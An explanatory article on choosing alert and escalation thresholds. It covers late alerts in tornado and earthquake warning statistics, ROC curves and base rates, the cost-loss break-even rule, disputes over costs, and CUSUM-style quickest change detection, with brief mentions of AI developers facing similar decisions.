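# False Alarms and Late Warnings: Setting Alert Thresholds for Safety-Critical Escalation

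## What is an alert threshold, and what errors can it make?

An alert threshold is the level of evidence at which someone must sound an alarm or escalate, which means passing a warning or decision to a higher authority or outside the organisation. Weather services have such thresholds for tornado warnings, and nuclear plants for declaring emergencies. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also have to choose a threshold when they decide whether to hold back a model, report an incident to a government or report a user to the police. The evidence is rarely conclusive while there is still time to act on it. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but it delays real warnings and means that some are never given.

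In a road-ice warning system, for example, a computer uses weather station readings to estimate the probability that ice will form within a fixed period. It updates this estimate every half hour. The road crew gets an alert when the probability, called the warning signal, reaches a chosen value, called the alert threshold. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) evaluates a system of roughly this kind.

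Each check can end in four ways. If ice forms after an alert, the alert was a hit. If ice forms and no alert came, that is a miss. An alert with no ice to follow is a false alarm, and silence with no ice to follow is a correct silence, by far the most common result. These four make up the usual table for judging a warning system, but it has no row for an alert that reaches the crew when cars are already sliding. Adding one gives five outcomes:

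| | Ice forms | No ice forms |
|---|---|---|
| Alert in time to act | Hit | False alarm |
| Alert too late to act | Late alert | (does not arise) |
| No alert | Miss | Correct silence |

### Where late alerts go in the count

Tornado statistics show how much the hit rate can depend on that extra row. In 2016 US forecasters warned of 50% of tornadoes before they began and another 14% while they were on the ground; the remaining 36% got no warning. The hit rate was 50% or 64%, depending on whether the late warnings count as hits. Until October 2007 the National Weather Service officially counted both kinds of warning as hits. Brooks and Correia (2018) point out in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that, under that rule, a service that warned of every tornado only after it had formed would have scored 100%.

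The opposite convention counts late alerts as misses. Meier (2017), in *How “good” are real-time ground motion predictions from Earthquake Early Warning systems?*, does this for earthquake alerts, which seismic networks send after detecting the first waves but before strong shaking has spread. This reflects the experience of the person waiting for the warning, but it combines two faults that may need different repairs. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, replayed recordings of the two large earthquakes of February 2023 in Türkiye through an algorithm used in the United States, and tried three alert thresholds. In the second earthquake, about 30% of the alerts to the worst-hit areas came late under all three. Seismic stations were sparse there, and the algorithm took ten seconds to issue its first alert. More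 stations might have shortened that delay, but a lower threshold could not have.

Google's engineers classify late alerts separately, as correct but not useful. Their Android system sends a "Be Aware" notification where it expects weak shaking and a full-screen "Take Action" alarm where it expects moderate or stronger shaking. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) examined both types of alert for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. The weaker notification covered 90% of the people in the shaken region in time. Of the roughly eight million people who experienced moderate shaking, 99% lived where no "Take Action" alarm went out, and for the other 1% it came 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking arrived. The system had slightly underestimated the earthquake, and the area that met the higher threshold stayed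 too small. Most of these people had at least received the weaker notification.

Whether an alert is late depends on what the recipient has to do. Marcou and colleagues cite a median of nine seconds for getting under a table. In their simulation of the first earthquake, the city of Gaziantep gets about five seconds of warning before the first strong waves. A scorer would record that alert as a hit, even though many people would not have taken cover in time. An alert that comes with the first tremors may still leave time to act, because the worst shaking may come later. The useful test compares the lead time (from the alert to the harm) with the time that the protective action takes.

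### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) worked out the effect of changing the threshold for an ideal system that knows an earthquake's size and position the moment it begins. Even then, the shaking at any one place typically differs from the best prediction by a factor of about two, so the system can only give a probability that it will be damaging. They simulated ten million earthquakes across California for a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds a fifth of gravity.

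| Alert when the probability of damage reaches | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 6% |
| 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 10% | 27% | 70% |

In the middle row, the system alerts whenever damage is more likely than not, yet it misses nearly three quarters of the damaging events. Small and distant earthquakes vastly outnumber large, close ones. Each small or distant earthquake has only a tiny chance of shaking the user unexpectedly hard, so none reaches the 50% threshold, but together they cause most of the damaging shaking.

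No choice of threshold can make both kinds of error rare, but better evidence can. In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan describe two separate ways to improve a yes-or-no diagnosis. One is to make it more accurate with better evidence, and the other is to choose a threshold that better balances the true cases found against the false alarms raised.

Tornado warnings have changed both because forecasters improved and because the threshold moved. Between 1986 and the mid-2000s, the share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from about a quarter to two thirds, while the share of warnings that proved false slowly fell. Since both errors became less common, forecasters must have been getting better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. From 2012, false alarms fell again, but by 2013–16 only about half of tornadoes had advance warning, and the average lead time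 for those that did had dropped from 18.8 minutes to under 16. Brooks and Correia interpret this as a new emphasis on avoiding false alarms, though the Weather Service also shortened the standard duration of its warnings in 2012, so the threshold was not the only change. Differences in tornado strength account for less than a tenth of the fall in advance warnings.

Meier estimated roughly how much better evidence could improve earthquake alerts. Using 15,553 recordings from 238 earthquakes, Meier compared a method like those in operation with an idealised one that knows the size and extent of the earthquake at once. At a low shaking level, the ordinary method caught nearly every case but gave more than 50 false alerts for every 100 real events. The idealised method could catch 95% with about 10 false alerts per 100 real events. It also did much better for the strongest shaking, where the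 ordinary method did worst. No real system will have perfect knowledge, so these results are an upper limit on the possible improvement.

### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard graph whose name comes from radar, separates the quality of the evidence from the choice of threshold. Its vertical axis is the hit rate, the share of real events that get an alert. Its horizontal axis is the false alarm rate, the share of safe cases or periods that get one. Each point on the curve represents a possible threshold. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) introduced the curve to readers of medical images by starting from a threshold that they can move.

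The lie detector supplies some sample points. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a test somewhat better than real polygraphs, applied to government employees:

- With a threshold so strict that nobody ever fails, the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both 0%.
- A strict but usable threshold catches 20% of spies and flags 0.4% of loyal staff.
- A sensitive threshold catches 80% of spies and flags 16% of loyal staff.
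- If everybody fails, both rates are 100%.

The curve through these points climbs steeply at first, where loosening the threshold slightly catches many more spies with few extra false alarms. It then flattens, and each additional spy caught brings many more false alarms. A worthless test would give a straight diagonal, because it would flag spies and loyal staff at the same rate. Better evidence moves the curve towards the top left corner, where every spy fails and everyone else passes. The area under the curve is a common summary of accuracy, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The test in the example scores 0.90. The median was 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data that the National Research Council collected.

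The horizontal axis can mislead because it depends on how many safe cases the analyst chooses to count. Meier notes that including places up to 1,000 km from each earthquake would push correct silences above 99.9% of all cases without improving the system. Meier therefore measures false alerts against the number of real events. The road station doesn't have this problem because it makes exactly 48 checks a day.

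### Why most alerts for rare events are false

The ROC curve also leaves out the base rate, which is how often the feared event occurs among all the cases or periods watched. Suppose that ice follows 1 in every 1,000 checks at the road station, and that the system is excellent, with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate. In 100,000 checks, nearly six years of operation, ice follows 100. The system gives an alert at 99 of those. It also gives one at 1% of the 99,900 safe checks, which makes 999 false alarms. The crew receives 1,098 alerts, of which 99 are real:

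99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

The other 91% of alerts are false, and this share is called the false alarm ratio. The false alarm rate is still 1%. An engineer who wants to know how often the system errs on a safe night needs the rate, while a driver woken by an alert needs the ratio to judge how likely that alert is to be false.

Raising the hit rate to 100% would barely help, since the share of real alerts would stay at about 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall tenfold, to about 0.1%. When events are rare, there are so many safe periods that even a small false alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones.

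The similar names cause confusion. *False alarms and close calls* (2007) gives a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for US tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that about three in four warnings had no tornado. This is a false alarm ratio, and a *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) corrected the term. The mistake persists in work by Mousavi and colleagues, who report a "false positive rate" of 1% for the Istanbul earthquake but divide false alerts by all alerts. Minson and colleagues use "false alert rate" to mean false alerts divided by correct alerts. Published figures cannot be compared without checking their denominators.

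The number of false alarms also depends on how an analyst counts alerts. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* counts false alarms per half-hourly check, so an alert that stands for three hours without ice adds six to the total, although the crew may remember it as one. With this method, a 1% false alarm rate means about one false alarm every two days.

The polygraph example has the same base rate, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, but a much weaker test. At the sensitive threshold 1,606 people fail, including 8 spies, and at the strict threshold 41 fail, including 2 spies. The strict threshold therefore raises the share of alerts that are correct from 0.5% to 5%, but it also raises the number of spies who pass from two to eight. The National Research Council found neither result good enough for screening employees. It advised that if agencies used the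 polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, not directly to action against the employee.

### Different kinds of escalation

That advice depends on what an alert triggers. A false alarm that takes up an investigator's afternoon is easier to accept than one that ends an employee's career. Escalation takes at least four forms, which differ in how much time they take, how much harm they can do, and how easily people can undo them.

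An internal alert prompts a colleague or manager to look again. It usually takes little time, and whoever raised it can withdraw it. A notification to an authority, such as a regulator or the police, takes up other people's time and may start a process the sender no longer controls. Even if the sender corrects the report, the recipient will remember it. A public warning changes what many people do at once. Earthquake alerts are so hard to cancel that Meier assumes no one can recall them. Under that assumption, a single overestimate lasting half a second is enough to cause a false alarm.

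Among responses to an alert, halting operations varies most in how disruptive and expensive it is. Minson and colleagues report that an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, and for that reason they doubt that earthquake alerts suit such plants. Slowing a train disrupts little, because the driver can speed up again a minute later. In remarks published by the US Geological Survey, Meier lists slowing trains, taking cover, and putting down saws or chemicals as actions worth taking before anyone knows how large the earthquake will be.

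An organisation can therefore set a low threshold for a second look and a much higher one for a shutdown, with a gap that depends on how much harm each error does. Google's two earthquake alerts work this way. In the Istanbul earthquake, the first "Be Aware" notification went out within six seconds of the start, and the first "Take Action" alarm followed less than four seconds later, once the estimated magnitude had grown. A false "Be Aware" notification is less disruptive partly because it respects a phone's do-not-disturb setting, so people can sleep through it. The earthquake struck at 12:49 in the afternoon, but Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night the "Be Aware" notifications would mostly have failed to wake people, and only the "Take Action" alarm would have woken them.

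## How do the costs of each error set the threshold?

Salting roads too often wastes salt and working hours, while salting too seldom leads to crashes. By comparing the costs of these mistakes, a road crew can work out how likely ice must be to justify an alert.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that salting the road costs C, that ice on an unsalted road causes a loss L, and that salting prevents the whole loss. Let p be the probability of ice. A crew that salts pays C whether or not ice forms. A crew that stays at home pays L with probability p, so its expected cost is pL. Salting is cheaper on average when

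pL > C, or p > C/L

The two choices have the same expected cost at p = C/L, the break-even probability. If salting costs 1 and an accident costs 200, the crew should salt whenever the probability of ice exceeds 0.5%. The threshold depends only on the ratio, so it would be the same with costs of 10 and 2,000.

The rule also has a form that uses the costs of the two errors. A false alarm wastes C. A miss costs L, but a crew with perfect foresight would still have paid C for salt, so the mistake itself adds only L − C. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) calls this difference the economic regret. If C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, then

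C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss) = C / (C + L − C) = C/L

This form is useful when nobody can put a price on the loss, because people need only judge how much worse one error is than the other. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, illustrate it with an imaginary river town whose residents make that judgement for three flood levels:

| River height | Consequence | A miss compared with a false alarm | Alert threshold |
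|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 m | Flooded causeway, long detours | Equally bad | 50% |
| Over 4 m | Primary school closes | 3 times worse | 25% |
| Over 6 m | A third of the town cut off | 4 times worse | 20% |

The residents consider accuracy ten times as important for the highest warning as for the lowest, yet the threshold falls only from 50% for the lowest to 20% for the highest. Higher stakes do not lower the threshold much if they make both errors worse, and a needless evacuation is a far worse error than a needless detour sign. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather forecasting model, gives typical cost-loss ratios of about 1% to 20% for severe weather in general.

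### Where the rule comes from

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, traces it to a 1950 paper by J. C. Thompson. That same year, Gringorten derived an equivalent model in "Forecasting by Statistical Inferences" to show that forecasters should supply probabilities and leave decisions to forecast users. Ångström's "On the Effectivity of Weather Warnings" and Bilham's "A Problem in Economics" had set out a similar structure in 1922 for forecasts without probabilities.

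Engineers reached the same result while working out how to tell a radar echo from noise. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set out their signal detection theory in 1954, and *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied it to people watching for a light against a uniform background.

### How the base rate enters

The cost-loss model starts from a probability, but a detector usually gives a raw reading, such as a temperature or an echo. Signal detection theory uses the likelihood ratio to convert the break-even probability into a threshold for that reading. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the reading is when the event is coming than when it is not.

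By Bayes' theorem, the odds of ice after a reading equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If b is the base rate, the odds beforehand are b/(1 − b). The break-even odds are C_FA/C_miss, so the crew should alert when

likelihood ratio > (1 − b)/b × C_FA/C_miss

With costs of 1 and 200, C_FA/C_miss is 1/199. If ice follows one check in 1,000, the required ratio is 999/199, or about 5, so the crew should salt only after a reading at least five times as probable before ice as on a safe night. If ice follows one check in 100, the required ratio falls to about 0.5. The crew should then salt even after a mildly reassuring reading, because the risk was already above the break-even probability before the reading.

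The base rate also affects how many false alarms come with each additional hit. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use illustrative figures to compare two thresholds for reading breast X-rays. The stricter one detects 80% of cancers and flags 20% of healthy women, while the more lenient one detects 95% and flags 50%. If 5% of the women have cancer, the lenient threshold adds 38 false alarms for each additional cancer found, so it is the better choice if missing a cancer is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 woman in 200 had cancer, the same change in threshold would add 398 false alarms for each additional cancer found.

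People easily overlook base rates when setting a threshold. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) reviews a long debate among philosophers about how moral values should affect standards of evidence, and finds that they have paid very little attention to base rates.

### Why a good threshold can produce mostly false alarms

If the crew salts on 200 nights when the chance of ice is exactly 0.5%, it spends 200 and can expect to prevent one loss of 200. It breaks even, although 199 of the 200 alerts are false. At a 2% chance of ice, the crew spends 50 on average to prevent each loss of 200, and 98% of the alerts are still false.

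The excellent road-ice system in the previous section is well worth having, even though most of its alerts were false. If each of its 1,098 alerts costs 1 and its single miss costs 200, the total is 1,298. Without the system, all 100 cases of ice would have been misses, costing 20,000.

A weaker sensor shows what happens when a manager tries to improve the false alarm ratio by raising the threshold. Kaivanto and Steel describe a test whose scores follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart. At a middling threshold it has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%. A road sensor of that quality, with the same costs and base rate as before, would give these results in 100,000 checks:

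| Policy | Cases of ice caught, out of 100 | Alerts that are false | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0 | no alerts | 20,000 |
| Raise the threshold until half the alerts are real | 1 or 2 | 50% | about 19,700 |
| Alert above the break-even probability | 58 | 98% | about 12,100 |

The manager who requires half the alerts to be real loses almost all the benefit of the sensor. A high false alarm ratio therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is bad, because the event may be rare, the evidence weak and the protection cheap.

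Critics made a related mistake about Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, which were some of the earliest. According to *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms, and he missed 23 tornadoes. Including his forecasts of no tornado, 96.6% were correct. A critic pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. That comparison treats a missed tornado as no worse than a false alarm. Never forecasting a tornado would have avoided the 72 false alarms but also lost the 28 correct tornado forecasts, so Finley's forecasts were worth having if a miss was more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

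The false alarm ratio can still show that the crew is alerting when the risk is too low, though not the opposite error. If the crew alerts only when the estimated risk is above 0.5%, at least one alert in 200 should be real over a long period. A lower share would mean that the system overstates the risk or that the crew is alerting below its threshold.

The cost of a false alarm also includes later effects, such as lost trust. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith calculate that if compliance rises in proportion to the warning threshold, the best threshold can be about 58% even when protection is cheap.

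### When people dispute the costs

The rule needs a cost for each error. People may disagree about how to compare a death with a day of lost schooling, or object to comparing them at all, but any threshold implies a comparison. Kaivanto and Steel call working back from a threshold to its implied costs "reverse engineering". A crew that salts only above a 10% probability acts as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. People who cannot agree on the right ratio may still agree that nine is too low. Kaivanto and Steel note that people also choose thresholds out of habit or convenience, so the implied ratio may not be one that anyone intended.

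Sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation over a range of assumptions, can show whether the dispute affects the decision. Suppose the parties' estimates of the loss range from 50 to 1,000 times the cost of salting. The break-even probability then lies between 2% and 0.1%. If the forecast gives a 10% chance of ice, everyone should favour salting, and at 0.05% nobody should. At 0.5% the parties still disagree, and someone with authority has to decide.

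Forecasters use the same method to judge their forecasts without choosing a particular user. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which tests six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, calculates their value for all cost-loss ratios between 0 and 1. A perfect forecast scores 1, and the best policy based on the base rate alone scores 0. For each ratio, the study reports the score at the best threshold. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* does the same, and notes that this is the forecast's maximum value, so a crew that fixes its threshold in advance may save less.

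The basic rule assumes that the user cares only about average expense, so it can mislead even when nobody disputes the sums of money. Richardson notes this limit in *Predictability and economic value*. A loss of 200 may be a nuisance to a county but ruin a small haulage firm. The usual remedy is to replace money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person concerned. If the loss would ruin the firm, L rises relative to C and the threshold falls. Utility accounts for attitudes to risk, but people who disagree about the value of a life will also disagree about its utility.

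### When the probabilities are poorly known

The rule gives the right threshold only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that ice follows about 10% of the forecasts that put its chance at 10%. Forecasters can check this for ordinary rain because they have many cases. Wilks cites about 12,000 US rain forecasts from half of 1980 alone. A rare disaster should follow only one in 200 of the forecasts that give it a 0.5% chance, so a check requires thousands of forecasts, and nobody may have that many. Some systems also cannot produce probabilities that small. *MW-Nowcast* runs several forecasts at once and uses the share that predict heavy rain as its probability. With 50 forecasts, this method gives probabilities only in steps of 2%, so it cannot distinguish 0.5% from zero.

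The crew can sometimes decide even when it is unsure of the probability. If it thinks the chance of ice is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, it can use the average of 1% and decide to salt. The average is enough because the expected loss rises in a straight line with the probability. This method fails when nobody has grounds for judging how likely each possibility is.

The statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rules don't use those weights. In the simplest version, the crew chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Salting loses at most 1 and staying at home can lose 200, so the crew salts every night of the year, whatever its instruments show.

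A milder version minimises the worst expected regret over all possible base rates. The crew keeps its sensor and sets the threshold so that the expected regret is the same whether or not ice is coming. With the weaker sensor described above, the crew would alert at about 75% of safe checks. If ice follows one check in 1,000, the total cost over 100,000 checks is about 75,000, nearly four times the cost of never alerting. The rule does badly here because it guards against base rates that no one believes, so it is more useful after the crew has ruled those out.

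Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, used the name "mini-max" for a more moderate rule. Thompson reasoned that a business with limited capital may not survive a run of losses, so it should lower its threshold to allow for errors in the forecast probabilities. In a test on 915 rain forecasts for Seattle, a user with a break-even probability of 40% lowered the threshold for protective action to 25%. Misses fell by about a third, from 122 to 79, and false alarms rose from 99 to 181, which increased the user's total expense by only about 3%. But Thompson estimated the errors from a long record of forecasts, which is seldom available for rare disasters.

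### When the worst loss has no limit

As the loss L grows, the threshold C/L approaches zero. If the loss is infinite, any chance above zero justifies any finite cost, so the alarm never stops and gives no information about when the danger is greater.

One reply is to set an upper limit on the estimated loss. A flood cannot destroy more than the town contains, so estimating the value of everything in the town gives a usable threshold. For harms that could spread without an obvious boundary or affect all future generations, the upper limit becomes another disputed estimate.

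An organisation can instead limit the share of real events it misses and accept the false alarms that result. It then doesn't have to decide how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm, but weak evidence can lead to a very large number of false alarms. To miss no more than one case of ice in 1,000, a crew with the weaker sensor would have to alert at about 86% of safe checks.

Precautionary rules call for action once there is credible evidence of serious or irreversible harm, even before anyone can calculate its probability. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This helps against opponents who demand proof before acting. It doesn't provide a threshold, because people must still decide what counts as credible evidence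 and compare costs to judge whether a measure is cost-effective.

A precautionary rule also contradicts itself when the precaution is dangerous. *Decisions decisions*, an article from the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF, applies the cost-loss rule to a regional governor who must decide whether to evacuate. An evacuation can kill frail patients, but refusing to evacuate might also cause deaths, so a governor told to avoid any action that might cause deaths could do neither. The governor has to compare the two risks, which requires at least rough probabilities. An AI developer deciding whether to hold back a model can face the same problem if delay also does harm.

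### When other people pay for the false alarms

The break-even calculation adds up costs as if they all fell on one person. That is roughly true in Taggart and Wilke's town, where the same residents sit through the detours and suffer the floods. But in aviation security, to which CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, applies signal detection theory, they fall on different people. A false alarm there means that officials treat a harmless traveller as dangerous, while the other passengers get the protection. An organisation that sets its own threshold may also leave out the costs that fall on outsiders.

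Wilks proposes publishing the probability and letting each person apply their own threshold. For example, a grower who can spend 1 to protect a crop or lose 20 if it is damaged should protect it when the probability of damage is above 5%. With a set of forecasts that Wilks constructs as an example, acting on the probabilities costs this grower 0.71 per occasion, compared with 1 for protecting the crop every time. If the forecaster issues only a yes-or-no warning, at a threshold of 50%, following it costs 2.06, so the grower would do better to ignore it and protect the crop every time.

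Publishing probabilities works for growers, who can each decide separately, but not for a reactor shutdown or a report to the police, where one decision binds everyone and the person harmed by a false alarm cannot opt out. Those in charge can compensate the people they wrongly flag, or limit how often a false alarm may fall on the same person, even if this means missing more real cases. Neither choice follows from C/L, which depends on the size of the costs and not on who bears them.

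## How much later does a warning come when false alarms are reduced?

The break-even rule treats an alert as a single decision, made with the evidence at hand. But a road crew can usually wait for the next reading, which may prevent a false alarm. If the danger has already begun, waiting adds to the detection delay, the time between the start of a real event and the alert. Statisticians call the theory of this trade-off quickest change detection.

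### Watching for a change

Suppose the road station also measures how much water is on the surface. The readings vary randomly around a steady average until a drain blocks at some unknown time, and then they vary around a higher average. After each reading, the crew must either raise the alarm or wait for the next one. An alarm before the drain blocks is false, and after it blocks, each further reading the crew waits for adds to the delay.

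The simplest method is the control chart that Walter Shewhart designed for factories, which gives an alarm when a single reading falls outside fixed limits. These limits are often three standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings normally spread) either side of the average. If the readings follow a bell curve, about one in 370 falls outside these limits by chance. If the blocked drain raises the average by one standard deviation, the chart takes about 44 readings on average to detect it. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection* that the chart is slow to find small changes because it uses only the latest reading. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from past and current readings.

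### Page's CUSUM procedure

Page's procedure is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. To detect a rise of one standard deviation, the crew does the following after each reading:

1. Express the reading as a number of standard deviations above or below the normal average.
2. Subtract 0.5, which is half the rise it wants to detect.
3. Add the result to a running total.
4. If the total is below zero, set it back to zero.
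5. Raise the alarm if the total exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 5.

In this made-up example, the drain blocks after the third reading:

| Reading number | Reading | After subtracting 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
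| 9 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.4 (alarm) |

The alarm comes seven readings after the drain blocks. No single reading is extreme, so Shewhart's chart would still be silent.

The crew subtracts 0.5 because that is halfway between the old average and the new one. A reading above that point is more probable after the change than before, and a reading below it is less probable. More generally, each step adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the measure of evidence from the previous section. For a bell curve that shifts by one standard deviation, this logarithm equals the reading minus 0.5. It is negative on average before the change and positive on average afterwards.

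Without the reset to zero, months of normal readings would push the total far below zero, and after a real change it would have to climb all the way back before the alarm could sound. The reset also means the crew doesn't have to guess when the change began, because the total always equals the evidence for a change counted from the starting point that makes that evidence strongest.

A CUSUM chart with these settings, used to detect both rises and falls, gives a false alarm about once in 465 readings, according to *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online statistics textbook. It detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 readings, according to *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a blog post from the software company JMP. CUSUM therefore gives fewer false alarms than Shewhart's chart and detects this shift about four times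 as fast.

### What Shiryaev, Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page wanted a practical method and did not prove it was the best. Whether a method is best depends on the measures of delay and false alarms, which differ across the main results.

In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev assumed that the change has the same known chance of happening at each step. The watcher sets a limit on the probability of a false alarm and wants the shortest average delay within that limit. Shiryaev proved that the best procedure is to update, after every reading, the probability that the change has already happened, and to raise the alarm when that probability reaches a fixed threshold. Like the break-even rule, this compares a probability with a threshold, but the threshold also depends on what later readings might show.

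Often nobody knows how likely the change is at each step, and Gary Lorden's 1971 approach doesn't require that probability. It sets a minimum average time between false alarms, then seeks the shortest delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the worst moment and follows the most misleading readings. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when the running total is zero. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay as false alarms become very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this result as the first proof of optimality for this kind of problem. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, however frequent the false alarms.

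These proofs assume that the readings are independent and that the watcher knows how they behave before and after the change. Critics have called Lorden's measure too pessimistic. Moustakides later showed that it fits an adversary who sees the readings and picks the worst moment to strike. This may describe an intruder in a computer network, but not a fault such as a blocked drain.

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a rival to Cusum, is best when the change comes in the distant future, after many false alarms. In *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) compared the two for a shift in the average of a bell curve and found a significant difference only for small shifts. For larger shifts, the crew's choice of threshold matters more than which of the two methods it uses.

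### The price of fewer false alarms

When false alarms are rare, the best possible delay is approximately

average delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / D

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and both times are measured in readings. D, the information per observation, is the average amount each reading after the change adds to the running total when it uses the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a bell curve that shifts by *m* standard deviations, D = *m*²/2.

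The logarithm appears because delay grows linearly with the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. After a real change, the total rises by about D per reading, so it takes about *b*/D readings to reach a threshold *b*. Before the change, only an unlikely run of readings can push the total that high, and the mean time between false alarms grows roughly as e to the power *b*. Raising the threshold by 2.3 therefore makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds about 2.3/D readings to the delay.

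| Shift in the average | D | Extra readings for a tenfold cut in false alarms | Extra time with a reading every half hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2 | 1.2 | 35 minutes |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.3 hours |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | 18 | 9 hours |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.005 | 460 | nearly 10 days |

Halving the shift quadruples the added delay for the same cut in false alarms. A sensor with half the random variation would double the shift measured in standard deviations, reducing that added delay to a quarter.

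Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations of Shiryaev's procedure, for a shift of one standard deviation, agree well with the formula. Cutting the probability of a false alarm tenfold, from 0.56% to 0.056%, raised the average delay from 13.9 readings to 18.6. A further hundredfold cut raised it to 27.6, adding about 4.5 readings for each factor of ten. The formula is less accurate for the total delay. For the textbook chart with one false alarm per 465 readings, it gives about 12 readings, while the chart takes about 10.

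When the evidence is strong, a large reduction in false alarms can add little delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, going from one false alarm a day to one every ten years delays the warning by about 16 readings, or eight hours. Whether the crew can wait the extra eight hours depends on how soon the water will freeze.

The same formula gives a rough limit on how rare false alarms can be when there is a deadline. If the average delay must be no more than *n* readings, the mean time between false alarms can be at most about e to the power D*n* readings. Suppose the water freezes six hours after the drain blocks, which allows 12 readings. With a shift of one standard deviation, the crew would get a false alarm about every eight days at best. With a shift of half a standard deviation, they would get one every two or three hours, and no threshold could make false alarms rarer and still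 meet the limit on delay. These figures are optimistic, because with an average delay of six hours, many of the real alerts would come after the water had frozen.

Reducing false alarms also adds more delay if the crew sets the chart for the wrong size of change. The chart above subtracts 0.5 from each reading. If the average rises by only 0.5, the total has no upward trend and reaches the threshold only through random variation. According to JMP, detection then takes about 38 readings. By a standard approximation, a tenfold cut in false alarms would add about 34 more, compared with 18 for a chart designed for the smaller shift. Lorden proposed a procedure that estimates the size of the shift from the readings. When false alarms are rare enough, it is about as fast as a procedure designed for the actual size, but it has to store and re-examine past readings.

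### Hazards that grow while the watcher waits

The theory so far counts each reading of delay as equally costly. Many hazards grow, so that the tenth day of delay does far more harm than the first. If a hazard doubles every *T* days, raising the size that triggers an alert by a factor of *k* delays the alert by *T* × log₂(*k*) days. With a doubling time of 3 days, a tenfold higher trigger costs

3 × log₂(10) ≈ 10 days

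Suppose an infection doubles every 3 days and local hospitals can cope with 1,000 cases. A health department that issues an alert at 10 cases has about 20 days before the hospitals are full. If it waits for 100 cases, it has about 10 days. If protective measures take two weeks to work, only the earlier alert comes in time, even though the hospitals still look nearly empty at 100 cases.

Raising the trigger tenfold is different from cutting false alarms tenfold. Suppose the signal doubles every 3 days while the random variation in the data stays the same. The information in each reading then quadruples every 3 days, because D depends on the square of the shift. Going from one false alarm per 465 readings to one per 4,650 would delay the alert by less than a day, and the outbreak would grow by about a sixth during the delay. This rough calculation assumes that the department knows the pattern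 of growth in advance. It suggests that a department troubled by false alarms should first try requiring somewhat stronger evidence of growth before resorting to waiting for a much larger outbreak.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting can be the right choice if the next piece of evidence is reliable and the protection will still work. Suppose the owner of a riverside warehouse can move the stock at a cost of 1, and a flood would destroy stock worth 20. Tomorrow the owner will know for certain whether the flood is coming, but by then some roads may be under water, so moving the stock may save only a share *s* of it.

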